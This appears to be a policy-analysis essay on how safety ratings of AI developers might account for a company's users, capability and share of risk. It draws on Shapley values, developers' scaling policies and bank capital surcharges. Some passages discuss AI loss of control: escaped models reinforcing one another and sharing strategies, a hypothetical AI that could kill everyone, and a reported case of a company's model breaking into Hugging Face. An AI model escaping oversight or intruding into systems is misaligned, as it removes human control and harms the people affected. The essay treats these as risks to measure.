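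The proportion probably differs by type of misuse. Someone who asks a chatbot on impulse to undress a person in a photo is likely to use the app already on their phone. This kind of misuse should therefore grow roughly with the number of users, much as accidents do. A group that spends months planning an attack has time to compare models.

Raters would also have trouble identifying the model that is easiest to misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that companies may keep some safeguards confidential and that outsiders can't infer all of them from a model's behaviour. They are discussing companies judging their rivals, but a rater relying on public information would have the same difficulty.

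### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer can no longer stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that a second model like it could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the exact figure is slightly less than double:

chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01) = 1.99%

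The missing 0.01% is the chance that both models cause an event. A plain sum counts that case twice, which makes sense for accidents because two injured people are worse than one. But if a single loss of control would be a worldwide disaster, a second one could add little harm.

Agent-hours measure exposure to this harm better than user counts do. Suppose A runs 20 million agent-hours a year, each with a 1 in 2 billion chance of starting such an event. B runs 2 million, each with a chance ten times higher, 1 in 200 million. Each developer then has about a 1% chance of starting one that year, so B accounts for half the risk with 1% of the users. Nobody has measured these rates for real companies, and they would depend heavily on what the agents can do. If B's models were too weak to escape control, its chance would be zero.

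When each developer's probability of causing harm is small, the combined probability is close to the sum. Ten developers with a 1% chance each give 9.6%, compared with a sum of 10%. The gap grows as the probabilities rise. Ten developers with a 10% chance each give 65%, while a sum would wrongly give 100%. Small risks can add up to the danger described in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, where every new model looks safe enough compared with those already available but the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

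The chances are probably not fully independent, because developers build their models in similar ways. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, acknowledges this in a footnote. If the main uncertainty is whether the shared technology is safe at all, developers will tend to succeed or fail together.

Studies of ordinary mistakes show that errors by models from different companies are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Shared wrong answers are only indirect evidence about loss of control, but they make it harder to assume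 that models would fail independently.

A correlation changes the total as follows:

chance of at least one event = chance for A + chance for B − chance of both

Nobody has shown that the 0.77 figure applies to loss of control. If it did, the chance of at least one event would fall from 1.99% to 1.23%, but the chance of both would rise from 0.01% to 0.77%. Correlation therefore makes a disaster somewhere less likely but several at once much more likely.

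Several models escaping at once could do more harm than the same number escaping separately. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might reinforce one another's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. The formula would then understate the expected harm, because it accounts only for whether an event happens, not how bad it is.

A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a situation in which the first developer to succeed determines the outcome. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. If the first such AI is safe, it stops any dangerous ones from appearing later. The chance that somebody builds one is 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 90% of that, or 89.3%. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 72% with one.

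Three independent 72% chances of disaster would combine to 97.8%, so the commenter's assumption that a safe AI can prevent later disasters makes a large difference. Under that assumption, a careful developer that builds a safe AI first lowers the total risk. Adding the developers' risks, or treating them as independent, leaves out this effect. The commenter's probabilities are illustrative, and there is little evidence that one safe system could reliably stop all the others.

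### Why one weight doesn't fit every harm

The two developers are the same in every row, and B always has about 1% of the users, but B's share of the total depends on the type of harm.

| Harm | Total per year | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 2,200 serious harms | 9% |
| Misuse, B's model below the threshold | 5 successful attacks | 0% |
| Misuse, B's model above the threshold and all attackers switch | 50 successful attacks | 100% |
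| Loss of control | 1.99% chance | About half |

Multiplying users by leak rates gives B a 9% share in every row. That share is right for accidents, but it overstates B's contribution to misuse before B releases a capable model that attackers can reach, and greatly understates it afterward. Giving small developers a larger weight for every kind of harm would not fix this, because it would exaggerate B's share of accidents and of attacks that its model can't help with.

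A developer's share of misuse also depends on what other companies do. If a third developer released an equally capable model with even weaker safeguards, attackers who switch freely would leave B's model for the new one, and B's share would fall from 100% to zero even though B had changed nothing. B's accidents would stay the same. A rater can therefore estimate a company's accidents from that company's data alone, but estimating its share of misuse also requires data on its rivals.

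Mistral and Z.ai both have low safety grades and probably far fewer users than OpenAI, so weighting by users would make both look minor. For cyberattacks, though, Z.ai may deserve one of the highest weights in the Index if Anthropic's tests are right. Mistral may deserve almost no weight, but readers can't tell because the Index has no cyber evaluation of its flagship model.

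## A developer's share of the risk and the difference it makes

Adding up harms by company shows whose systems are involved, but not how much harm there would be if one company closed, because its users might switch to a rival with weaker precautions.

Suppose developer A has 40 units of use and lets through 2 harms per unit, while its rivals together have 60 units and let through 4 per unit. A contributes 80 harms and the rivals contribute 240, so A's share of the harms is 80 out of 320, or 25%.

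The difference A makes is the total risk with A in the market, 320, minus the total without it. If A closed and all its users moved to rivals, the rivals would have 100 units of use and the total would rise to 400, so the difference is −80. If none of them moved, the total would fall to 240, so the difference is 80. If half moved, the total would stay at 320, so the difference is 0. A's share of the risk is 25% in every case.

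In general,

difference made = exposure of A × (leak rate of A − share of users who move × rivals' leak rate)

This is zero when

share of users who move = leak rate of A / rivals' leak rate

In the example, the break-even share is 2/4, or half. If more than half of A's users would move to rivals if A closed, A's presence lowers total harm. A careless developer can't make this defence, because if A let through 6 harms per unit, the break-even share would be 150%, and closing A would reduce harm even if all its users moved to rivals.

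A developer whose existence doesn't change the total harm can still reduce it substantially by being more careful. If A halved its leak rate and kept its users, it would prevent 40 harms. Stricter safeguards might drive some users away, but A would have to lose a third of them to its rivals before the extra harm from those rivals cancelled out the improvement.

### Where the users would go

The rivals' average leak rate is the right figure only if A's users would spread out among rivals in proportion to each rival's size. Suppose half of the rivals' use is with a careful company that lets through 2 harms per unit and half is with a careless one that lets through 6, so the average is still 4. If everyone who left A chose the careful company, A could never lower the total number of harms, but if they all chose the careless one, A would lower the total once more than a third of its users would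 move.

The Index grades give a rough estimate of the break-even share for Anthropic, which has the best grade. The table uses the same three conversions from grades to leak rates as before, and assumes that without precautions the companies' models would do equal harm per unit of use.

| Rival that Anthropic's users would move to | Break-even share, straight line | Each grade point halves the leak rate | Each grade point cuts it tenfold |
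|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 81% | 77% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind | 72% | 64% | 22% |
| xAI | 45% | 25% | 1% |

If Anthropic's users would mostly go to OpenAI without it, Anthropic's presence lowers total harm only if at least about four-fifths of them would switch to another developer, unless each grade point cuts harm by far more than half. If they would go to xAI, a much smaller share is enough. ChatGPT and Gemini are the most popular alternatives, so the first two rows are probably closer to what would happen.

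Competition authorities estimate a similar figure, called the diversion ratio, when they review mergers. It is the share of customers leaving one product who would switch to a particular rival. For AI, a researcher could survey users or look at what they do during a long outage, although many people would just wait for the service to come back.

The share probably varies with the kind of use. A software company that relies on coding agents would replace them within days, whereas someone who had grown attached to one chatbot might stop using chatbots altogether. If a developer shut down, its researchers and chips would also move to other companies, so in the long run its rivals could gain capability as well as users.

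### When either developer would be enough

Suppose developers A and B have each released a model that can help criminals carry out 100 attacks a year, and the criminals can use either. Without A's model they would use B's, and vice versa. Neither developer makes any difference by itself, so their differences add up to zero, even though there would be no attacks if neither model existed.

Lawyers know this problem from the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either fire alone would have destroyed it. Each person who lit a fire could say that the house would have burned anyway.

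The Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this result. It is calculated by imagining the parties arriving one at a time, recording how much each adds on arrival, and averaging over every possible order. Whichever of A and B arrives first adds 100 attacks, and the other adds none. Each developer's average is therefore 50, and the two averages add up to the full 100.

The rule also works when one developer is more careful. In the earlier misuse example, where attackers switch freely, A alone would allow 5 attacks, B alone would allow 50, and both together would allow 50. If A arrives first, it adds 5 and B adds 45. If B arrives first, it adds 50 and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore 2.5 attacks and B's is 47.5, whereas counting the attacks that pass through each company's model would assign all 50 to B.

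It also applies to the example with 40 and 60 units of use. The table treats the rivals as one party and assumes that, if they disappeared, the same proportion of their users would move to A.

| Users who would move | Total without A | Difference A makes | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| Half | 320 | 0 | 70 |
| All | 400 | −80 | 60 |

A's Shapley value is still 60 harms even when its presence lowers the total. That value is a reasonable basis for dividing responsibility or the cost of a compensation fund, but it would be a bad guide to whether a government should close A, since closing it would add 80 harms.

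The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a separate party. If A split into two companies that each offered the same dangerous model, each of the three companies would bear a third of the responsibility, and B's share would fall from 50 attacks to 33. A careless new developer would also lower every existing developer's share, making them look better without preventing any attacks.

### Speeding up rivals and spreading precautions

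In the example so far, A's rivals have the same models and leak rates whether or not A exists. In practice, a developer can change both. An impressive release shows competitors what is possible and helps them raise money to match it. But publishing a good safety technique can lower leak rates at other companies.

Either effect could easily outweigh the direct one. If half of A's users would move to its rivals without it, A makes no direct difference. Suppose, though, that A's published research has cut its rivals' leak rate by 10%, to the current 4. Without A, the rate would have been 4.44 and the total 356 harms a year instead of 320, so A prevents 36. Suppose instead that A's releases have brought its rivals' progress forward by two months, and that harm doubles every year as models improve. Without A, the total would be 285, so A adds 35.

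The two effects nearly cancel. A 10% cut in rivals' leak rates is worth a delay of

12 × log₂(1 / 0.9) = 1.8 months

If harm doubled only every two years, the same cut would be worth 3.6 months. Nobody has measured either effect for a real company, and counting users wouldn't measure them. A developer's share of computing power may indicate how hard it is pushing the pace, but not how rivals respond.

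There is some evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic was among the first companies to publish a safety framework, and eleven others now have one, though this is partly because of the Seoul summit. More recently, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to jointly slow development of the most powerful models. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call and said he intended to place outside evaluators in his company's development teams.

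Influence over the law could matter more than either effect, because a law applies to every developer. In the example, a rule that cut everyone's leak rate by 10% would prevent 32 harms a year, as many as A could prevent by cutting its leak rate by 40%. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to set security requirements for developers, services that host models and businesses that build on them. OpenAI also reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators.

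Lobbying for safety rules can also benefit the company doing it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could let them write the rules for everyone else and so keep their lead. Anthropic has proposed that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which answers part of his complaint. Because a rule can both reduce harm and protect large companies, a rater would need to estimate its effect on harm separately.

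### Should a careful company be at the frontier?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, explains why it keeps developing AI. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the company argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this scenario has not happened yet but is likely enough to plan for.

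The argument is that customers would go to less careful companies and Anthropic would have less influence over how other developers behave. Its policy lists four ways the company hopes to influence them: setting an example, solving technical problems, working through industry groups and lobbying for better policy.

Critics who worry about existential risk reply that Anthropic's founders helped start the race. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders published work on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and size. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers that June, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta then pressed their managers for the resources to build larger models.

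One critic argues that no other company was prepared to train language models on that scale, so the founders can't say that someone else would have done it anyway. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The founders argued at the time that getting ahead would give them time to make powerful models safe before anyone released them. The critic answers that the later safety work was fairly superficial, and that customers and regulators would have forced any company to do much of it.

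This history is better evidence that one developer can speed up the others than that Anthropic does so today. Google's executives didn't commit fully until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, more than a year after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. By the time Anthropic sold a chatbot, several much richer companies were already racing, and one more competitor probably added less pressure than the first had. Anthropic now has some of the strongest models, though, so its releases may put more pressure on rivals than they used to.

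The disagreement depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic's policy describes a scenario in which they continue at the same speed. If they would slow down without a strong competitor close behind, stopping would have a benefit that a comparison with that scenario leaves out. But if Chinese developers and OpenAI would continue regardless, stopping would mostly remove a relatively careful company.

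An agreement among all the leading developers to slow down would remove the reason for carrying on, because users would have no faster rival to move to. InfoCom reports that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working on a joint safety framework for several weeks. Lawyers have warned that such coordination could count as restricting output, which would break US competition law. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China get ahead. Anthropic makes the same argument about rival developers.

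### Rating companies by harm per dollar

In an online discussion, one person asked others to rate AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent, on a scale where the worst company scores −100 and a good one might score +50. Someone replied with about −100 for an average company and about −75 for Anthropic. This person thought that Anthropic made things worse overall by adding competition, but that a superintelligent AI under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone than one under another company's control.

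A company's total effect is its score per dollar multiplied by its spending. If an average company scores −100 per billion dollars and spends $10 billion, its total is −1,000. Anthropic, at −75 per billion, would total −750 with the same budget and −1,500 with twice the budget. The two totals would be equal if Anthropic spent a third more than the average company. Anthropic therefore ranks better than an average-scoring company only if that company spends more than three quarters as much as Anthropic does.

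The multiplication assumes that every dollar does the same harm. The person who asked the question pointed out that this may be unfair to small companies, because even a tiny one adds a competitor to the race. Suppose that entering the race does 500 units of harm and each billion dollars spent adds 75. A company that spends $10 billion does 1,250 units of harm, or 125 per billion, and one that spends $100 billion does 8,000, or 80 per billion. The larger company does less harm per dollar but more than six times as much in total.

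The −75 was also only a middle guess. The same person saw a significant chance, though less than half, that Anthropic was the worst company of all, because its attention to safety might reassure people enough to prevent good regulation. If that chance were 30% and the score in that case were −150, the average would be

0.7 × −75 + 0.3 × −150 = −97.5

which wipes out nearly all of Anthropic's advantage. Another participant thought that Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI, since it draws people who worry about existential risk into commercial work, and said that the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. With uncertainty that wide, even a threefold difference in spending would not settle which company does more harm.

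These scores are guesses about the difference a company makes, including its effect on competition. A rater who uses them should not add a separate penalty for speeding up rivals, because that would count the same harm twice.

### Relaxing safeguards when rivals are careless

Some developers apply the same reasoning to themselves, in policies that let them relax their safeguards when a rival's are weaker.

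The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

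The requirement about overall risk is the main constraint. Suppose A, with its 40 units of use, let its leak rate rise from 2 to 3.9, just below its rivals' 4. For accidents, the total would rise from 320 to 396, so the clause should forbid the change. For attackers who can easily switch developers, the total might hardly change, although GovAI's researchers doubt that the conditions for this hold.

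OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase. If it and four other companies each accepted a 5% rise in total risk, one after another, the total would rise by 28%. A company that stays more protective than its rival can't become the worst, but one very careless developer could still give all the others room to relax. Even when this clause isn't invoked, the internal group that approves safeguards under the framework considers the baseline risk from other companies' models.

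OpenAI may change these rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The article also shows why companies care what their rivals do. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need, so a rival with the same chips and no monitoring could do about a fifth more work. OpenAI still adopted the monitoring, and paused some training for about two weeks, after its own model had broken into Hugging Face.

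Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it stopped promising to meet its strictest standards regardless of what others did. It still commits to some protections unconditionally, such as its current safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. But the measures it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low are now recommendations for the whole industry. Its promises about competitors mainly concern "highly capable" models, those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

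| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

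The table has no row for a careless competitor that is close behind, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to do so.

OpenAI's rule also favours caution more than Anthropic's does when the evidence about competitors is unclear. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic is committed to delaying only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its competitors are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

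Anthropic places some checks on marginal risk analysis, its term for arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. If it relies partly on this argument to proceed when the industry's risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors, must approve.

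Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company will assess both in its regular risk reports. Reporting both is better than reporting marginal risk alone, because two developers whose models are each sufficient for a disaster could both truthfully report a marginal risk of zero.

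According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Index described the weakening of earlier pledges to pause as "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If they are right, a leading company can spread lax standards as well as good ones.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led Anthropic's rewrite, defends the change by pointing out that earlier versions had always said the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The reviewers' complaint is still fair, because a pledge that lapses when rivals are careless offers little protection when people would most want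 it.

Conditional promises could still help if companies could verify one another's safeguards. Each company could then agree to be careful as long as the others were, and none would lose customers by keeping its promise. But a single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors, and having at least one careless company becomes more likely as more companies reach the frontier.

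## Building size into a rating

Bank regulators already adjust a safety requirement to a bank's size. Failures and near-failures of very large financial companies helped cause the 2007–08 crisis and the recession that followed. Regulators concluded that a chance of failure they could accept at a small bank might be too high at a very large one. They now make the largest banks hold extra capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses.

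### Scoring banks by the damage they could do

The international scores come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021). The committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, estimates how much a bank's failure would hurt the world economy. It uses 13 indicators in five categories, and each category is worth 20% of the score.

| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Everything the bank owns or has committed to lend |
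| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners; debts to foreigners |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms; borrowing from them; securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Assets it looks after for clients; payments; share and bond issues it underwrites; trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities it may sell |

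For each indicator, supervisors divide a bank's figure by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000. The banks' combined size at the end of 2024 was about €112 trillion, so a bank of €3.4 trillion had about 3% of the total and scored about 300 points for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

A bank with 130 points or more goes on a public list and must hold extra capital. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* (2025) sets the extra amount at 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets in the lowest band and 3.5% in the highest. Gandel (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that 29 banks were on the November 2026 list and that only JPMorgan had to hold an extra 2.5%.

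The Basel Committee scores banks on the damage their failure would do and deliberately ignores how likely they are to fail. Supervisors can override a score in rare cases, but only with evidence about the damage. JPMorgan's top ranking is therefore not evidence that it is badly run.

The Basel Committee rates banks' systemic importance by averaging their scores in several categories. In 2013 it found that one category, substitutability, was affecting the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. An AI rating that averaged users, revenue and computing power could likewise end up measuring mostly whichever one varied the most.

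### How much safer a larger bank must be

A damage score doesn't tell regulators how much capital to require. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) sets out how the US central bank worked that out for the largest American banks. It starts from a formula with the same form as the one for risk contributed:

expected loss = damage if the bank fails × chance that it fails

The Fed compares each bank on the list with a reference bank, which is large but not large enough to be listed. It then sets the listed bank's capital so that the expected loss from failure is the same for both banks. If the listed bank's failure would do four times as much damage, its failure must be a quarter as likely.

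To find out how much capital that takes, the Fed used the profits and losses of the 50 largest US banks from 1987 to 2014. It estimated how often a bank loses enough to use up a given amount of capital, which led to the formula

extra capital = 2.18 × ln(bank's damage score / reference bank's damage score)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A bank that would do twice as much damage needs about 1.5 points of extra capital, and one that would do four times as much needs about 3 points. Every further doubling adds another 1.5 points.

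The answer depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. The Fed considered four, and the table shows the result each would have given for JPMorgan, which had a score of 473 at the time. The ranges reflect statistical uncertainty in the 2.18 figure.

| Reference bank | Its damage score | Extra capital for JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 9.6% to 12.4% |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.7% to 7.4% |
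| The highest-scoring US bank below the cut-off | 51 | 4.2% to 5.5% |
| An imaginary bank exactly at the cut-off | 130 | 2.5% to 3.2% |

The Fed chose the last one, partly to match international practice. Data could not have settled the choice of reference bank, because it is a decision about how much expected loss to tolerate.

The Fed calculates a second score, which replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term borrowing from financial markets. Each bank must meet the higher of the two requirements. Both methods use bands 100 points wide, so a small change in a bank's size usually doesn't change its requirement.

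### What doesn't carry over to AI

A bank's capital requirement is a single number that regulators can raise, and the Fed could estimate how much each extra percentage point lowers the chance of failure. Nobody has a similar estimate for AI precautions. A regulator that wanted OpenAI to cut its leak rate to a quarter of its current level would not know how much more testing or monitoring to require.

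The Fed also had 27 years of results from 50 banks, but its estimates were still uncertain because the largest losses were rare. Failed banks dropped out of the data, and government rescues prevented some losses that would otherwise have appeared in it. The worst AI harms have no loss record, so any curve relating precautions to catastrophes would be mostly guesswork.

Equal expected loss is also a questionable goal for harms that add up. Suppose one chatbot company has 1 billion users, a hundred others have 10 million users each, and all of them let through 2 serious harms per million users a year. The large company accounts for 2,000 harms a year, and so do the small ones combined. If regulators used one of the small companies as the reference, the large company would have to become 100 times safer per user while the others changed nothing. Someone using a small company's chatbot would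 then face 100 times the risk of someone using the large company's.

The rule makes more sense for banks because one huge failure can be worse than many small ones. The Federal Reserve assumed for simplicity that damage rises in proportion to the score, but thought it probably rises faster. For example, a bank that has to sell a very large portfolio in a hurry pushes down prices for everyone else. Some AI harms may be similar. If thousands of businesses write their software with the same model and that model has a hidden flaw, they could all have to fix their systems in the same week.

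A bank can also lower its extra capital requirement by shrinking, which the Fed counts as an advantage of the rule. According to the BIS, the international organisation for central banks that hosts the Basel Committee, the average score of listed banks has fallen since 2013, mainly because they became less complex and less interconnected, while the average for other banks has risen. With AI, shrinking could increase risk if a careful developer's users moved to a careless rival.

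Basel scores banks on their share of industry totals, so a bank's score falls if every other bank grows, even if the bank itself stays the same. Scoring AI developers by share would also be a mistake for many harms, because a chatbot with 800 million users exposes 800 million people, however many others use Gemini. The Fed's second method suits AI better because it multiplies most indicators by fixed numbers instead.

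### Cut-offs in AI laws

AI laws mostly use size to decide which developers have to follow stricter rules, rather than to set how strict the rules are for each one.

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. EY (2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that the Commission can designate models below that level. The Commission can also change the threshold.

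Annex XIII lists the criteria for the Commission's decisions, including the number of registered end-users, training compute and benchmark results. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. This presumption concerns only reach, and the Commission still has to judge the model as a whole. According to the preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds could also reflect "the number of users" a model "may affect". The Commission's research centre has since published *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study on how to use that criterion.

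The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, bases developers' duties on both compute and revenue. The governor approved it in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Some duties apply to every frontier developer, but most apply only to large ones. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are also aimed at large developers.

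The compute figures that Epoch AI has estimated for six well-known models show how much depends on where the line is.

| Model | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 66 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 21 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | No | No |

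Kimi K2.5 falls below both thresholds even though it scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's capability index. The EU can still cover a model like this by designating it. GPT-5 is below California's threshold on these estimates, but OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if any other model it has trained is above the threshold.

Revenue has a different weakness as a measure of size. A company that gives away its model weights may earn very little while millions of people use copies of its models, so it could have a great deal of exposure and never count as "large".

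Cut-offs work reasonably well for laws, because a company can check whether it is covered. They are less useful in a rating of nine companies, most of which would probably be on the same side. A cut-off also puts a company just above it in the same group as one a hundred times its size.

### Four designs for a rating

The rater can answer the critic most directly by converting each grade into a leak rate, multiplying it by exposure and publishing the product as an estimate of the risk each company contributes. This produces a single ranking, in which a company can rise by being more careful or by limiting its release. But readers couldn't see the two uncertain numbers behind the ranking, and a company could also rise just by losing customers.

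Another option is to publish the grade and the exposure side by side. OpenAI's entry might read "C, about 800 million weekly users, models above the cyberattack threshold", and Mistral's "F, users unknown, no independent cyberattack test". This avoids converting grades into leak rates and allows a separate exposure figure for each kind of harm. But readers who want a ranking would probably use only the grades, as some press coverage of the Index already does.

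A rater could also demand more of larger developers for the same grade, just as regulators set higher capital requirements for larger banks. Under a strict application of the Fed's rule, a developer with, for example, ten times the exposure of another would need a leak rate ten times lower. The table shows the Index score a developer would need to match the expected harm of a reference developer with a score of 2.0 (a C), assuming their models are equally dangerous.

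| Exposure compared with the reference | Straight line from 0 to 4.3 | Each grade point halves the leak rate | Each grade point cuts it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.15 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 times | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 4.1 | Off the scale | 3.0 |
| 100 times | 4.3 | Off the scale | 4.0 |

Even Anthropic's score of 2.66 would be too low at only twice the reference exposure under the first two conversions, though under the third it would suffice up to about 4.6 times the reference exposure. Nearly every large company would fail a strict version of this rule, so readers would learn little about the differences between them.

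A milder version could deduct one step on the letter scale, 0.3 points, for each tenfold increase in users. The deduction might be zero below 10 million weekly users, 0.3 from 10 million to 100 million, and 0.6 from 100 million to 1 billion. OpenAI's 2.28 would become 1.68, a D+ instead of a C. Mistral would keep its 0.33 if it has fewer than 10 million weekly users. In that case, xAI's 0.65 would fall to 0.35, just above Mistral, if Grok has 90 million weekly users, but to 0.05, the lowest score, if Grok has 110 million. The available figure for Grok, 117 million, counts monthly users, so it doesn't show which deduction would apply.

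Banks face the same kind of jump at the edge of a band. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would make these jumps smaller. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported in December that the Fed was preparing to finalise its new framework. An AI rater could avoid the jumps by using a smooth formula, though readers would find it harder to check.

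Finally, a rater could compare companies only with others of similar size. The Federal Reserve does something similar with US banks that have at least $100 billion in assets. It has four categories of capital standards for them, and the strictest covers the banks on its list of the most systemically important. Size classes are fair to small companies and easy to explain. But with nine companies, each class would have only a few members. If OpenAI's class contained only Google DeepMind and Meta, its C would be the best grade in the class, and a casual reader might take that as praise. Classes also can't show whether a company in one contributes more risk than a company in another, which was the critic's question.

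Publishing grades and exposure side by side is the best default for a public index. It keeps the information that the other designs combine or hide, and readers who want a single score can multiply the two. Setting stricter standards for larger developers is better suited to a regulator, which can collect the data and explain its requirements in advance.

### Re-ranking four developers

The effect of multiplication is easiest to see with real companies. The figures below are illustrative because the weights are rough and nobody has measured the leak rates.

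| Company | Leak rate, straight line | Leak rate, tenfold per grade point (Anthropic = 1) | Capability weight | User weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.38 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.85 | 102 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | 0.92 | 214 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The capability weight halves for every 5 points a company trailed the leader on Epoch's index in May 2026. It is probably too low for xAI and may be too high for Mistral. The user weight is a company's users as a fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users. xAI's is an upper bound, Anthropic's comes from a forecast for the United States, and Mistral's is based on a guess of 8 million users.

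The next table ranks the companies by the risk they contribute, from most to least. The last row multiplies by both weights, which is the right calculation for a harm that depends on capability and grows with users. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Weights | Straight line | Tenfold per grade point |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Mistral 0.92, xAI 0.85, OpenAI 0.47, Anthropic 0.38 | Mistral 214, xAI 102, OpenAI 2.4, Anthropic 1 |
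| Capability | OpenAI 0.47, Mistral 0.29, Anthropic 0.24, xAI 0.16 | Mistral 66, xAI 19, OpenAI 2.4, Anthropic 0.64 |
| Users | OpenAI 0.47, xAI 0.13, Anthropic 0.07, Mistral 0.01 | xAI 15, OpenAI 2.4, Mistral 2.1, Anthropic 0.18 |
| Both | OpenAI 0.47, Anthropic 0.04, xAI 0.02, Mistral 0.003 | xAI 2.9, OpenAI 2.4, Mistral 0.7, Anthropic 0.12 |

Of the six possible pairs among the four companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic keep the same order in all eight calculations. OpenAI always contributes more, because it has a lower grade, more users and, on Epoch's May figures, a more capable model. This order agrees with the Index, so it doesn't support the critic's argument.

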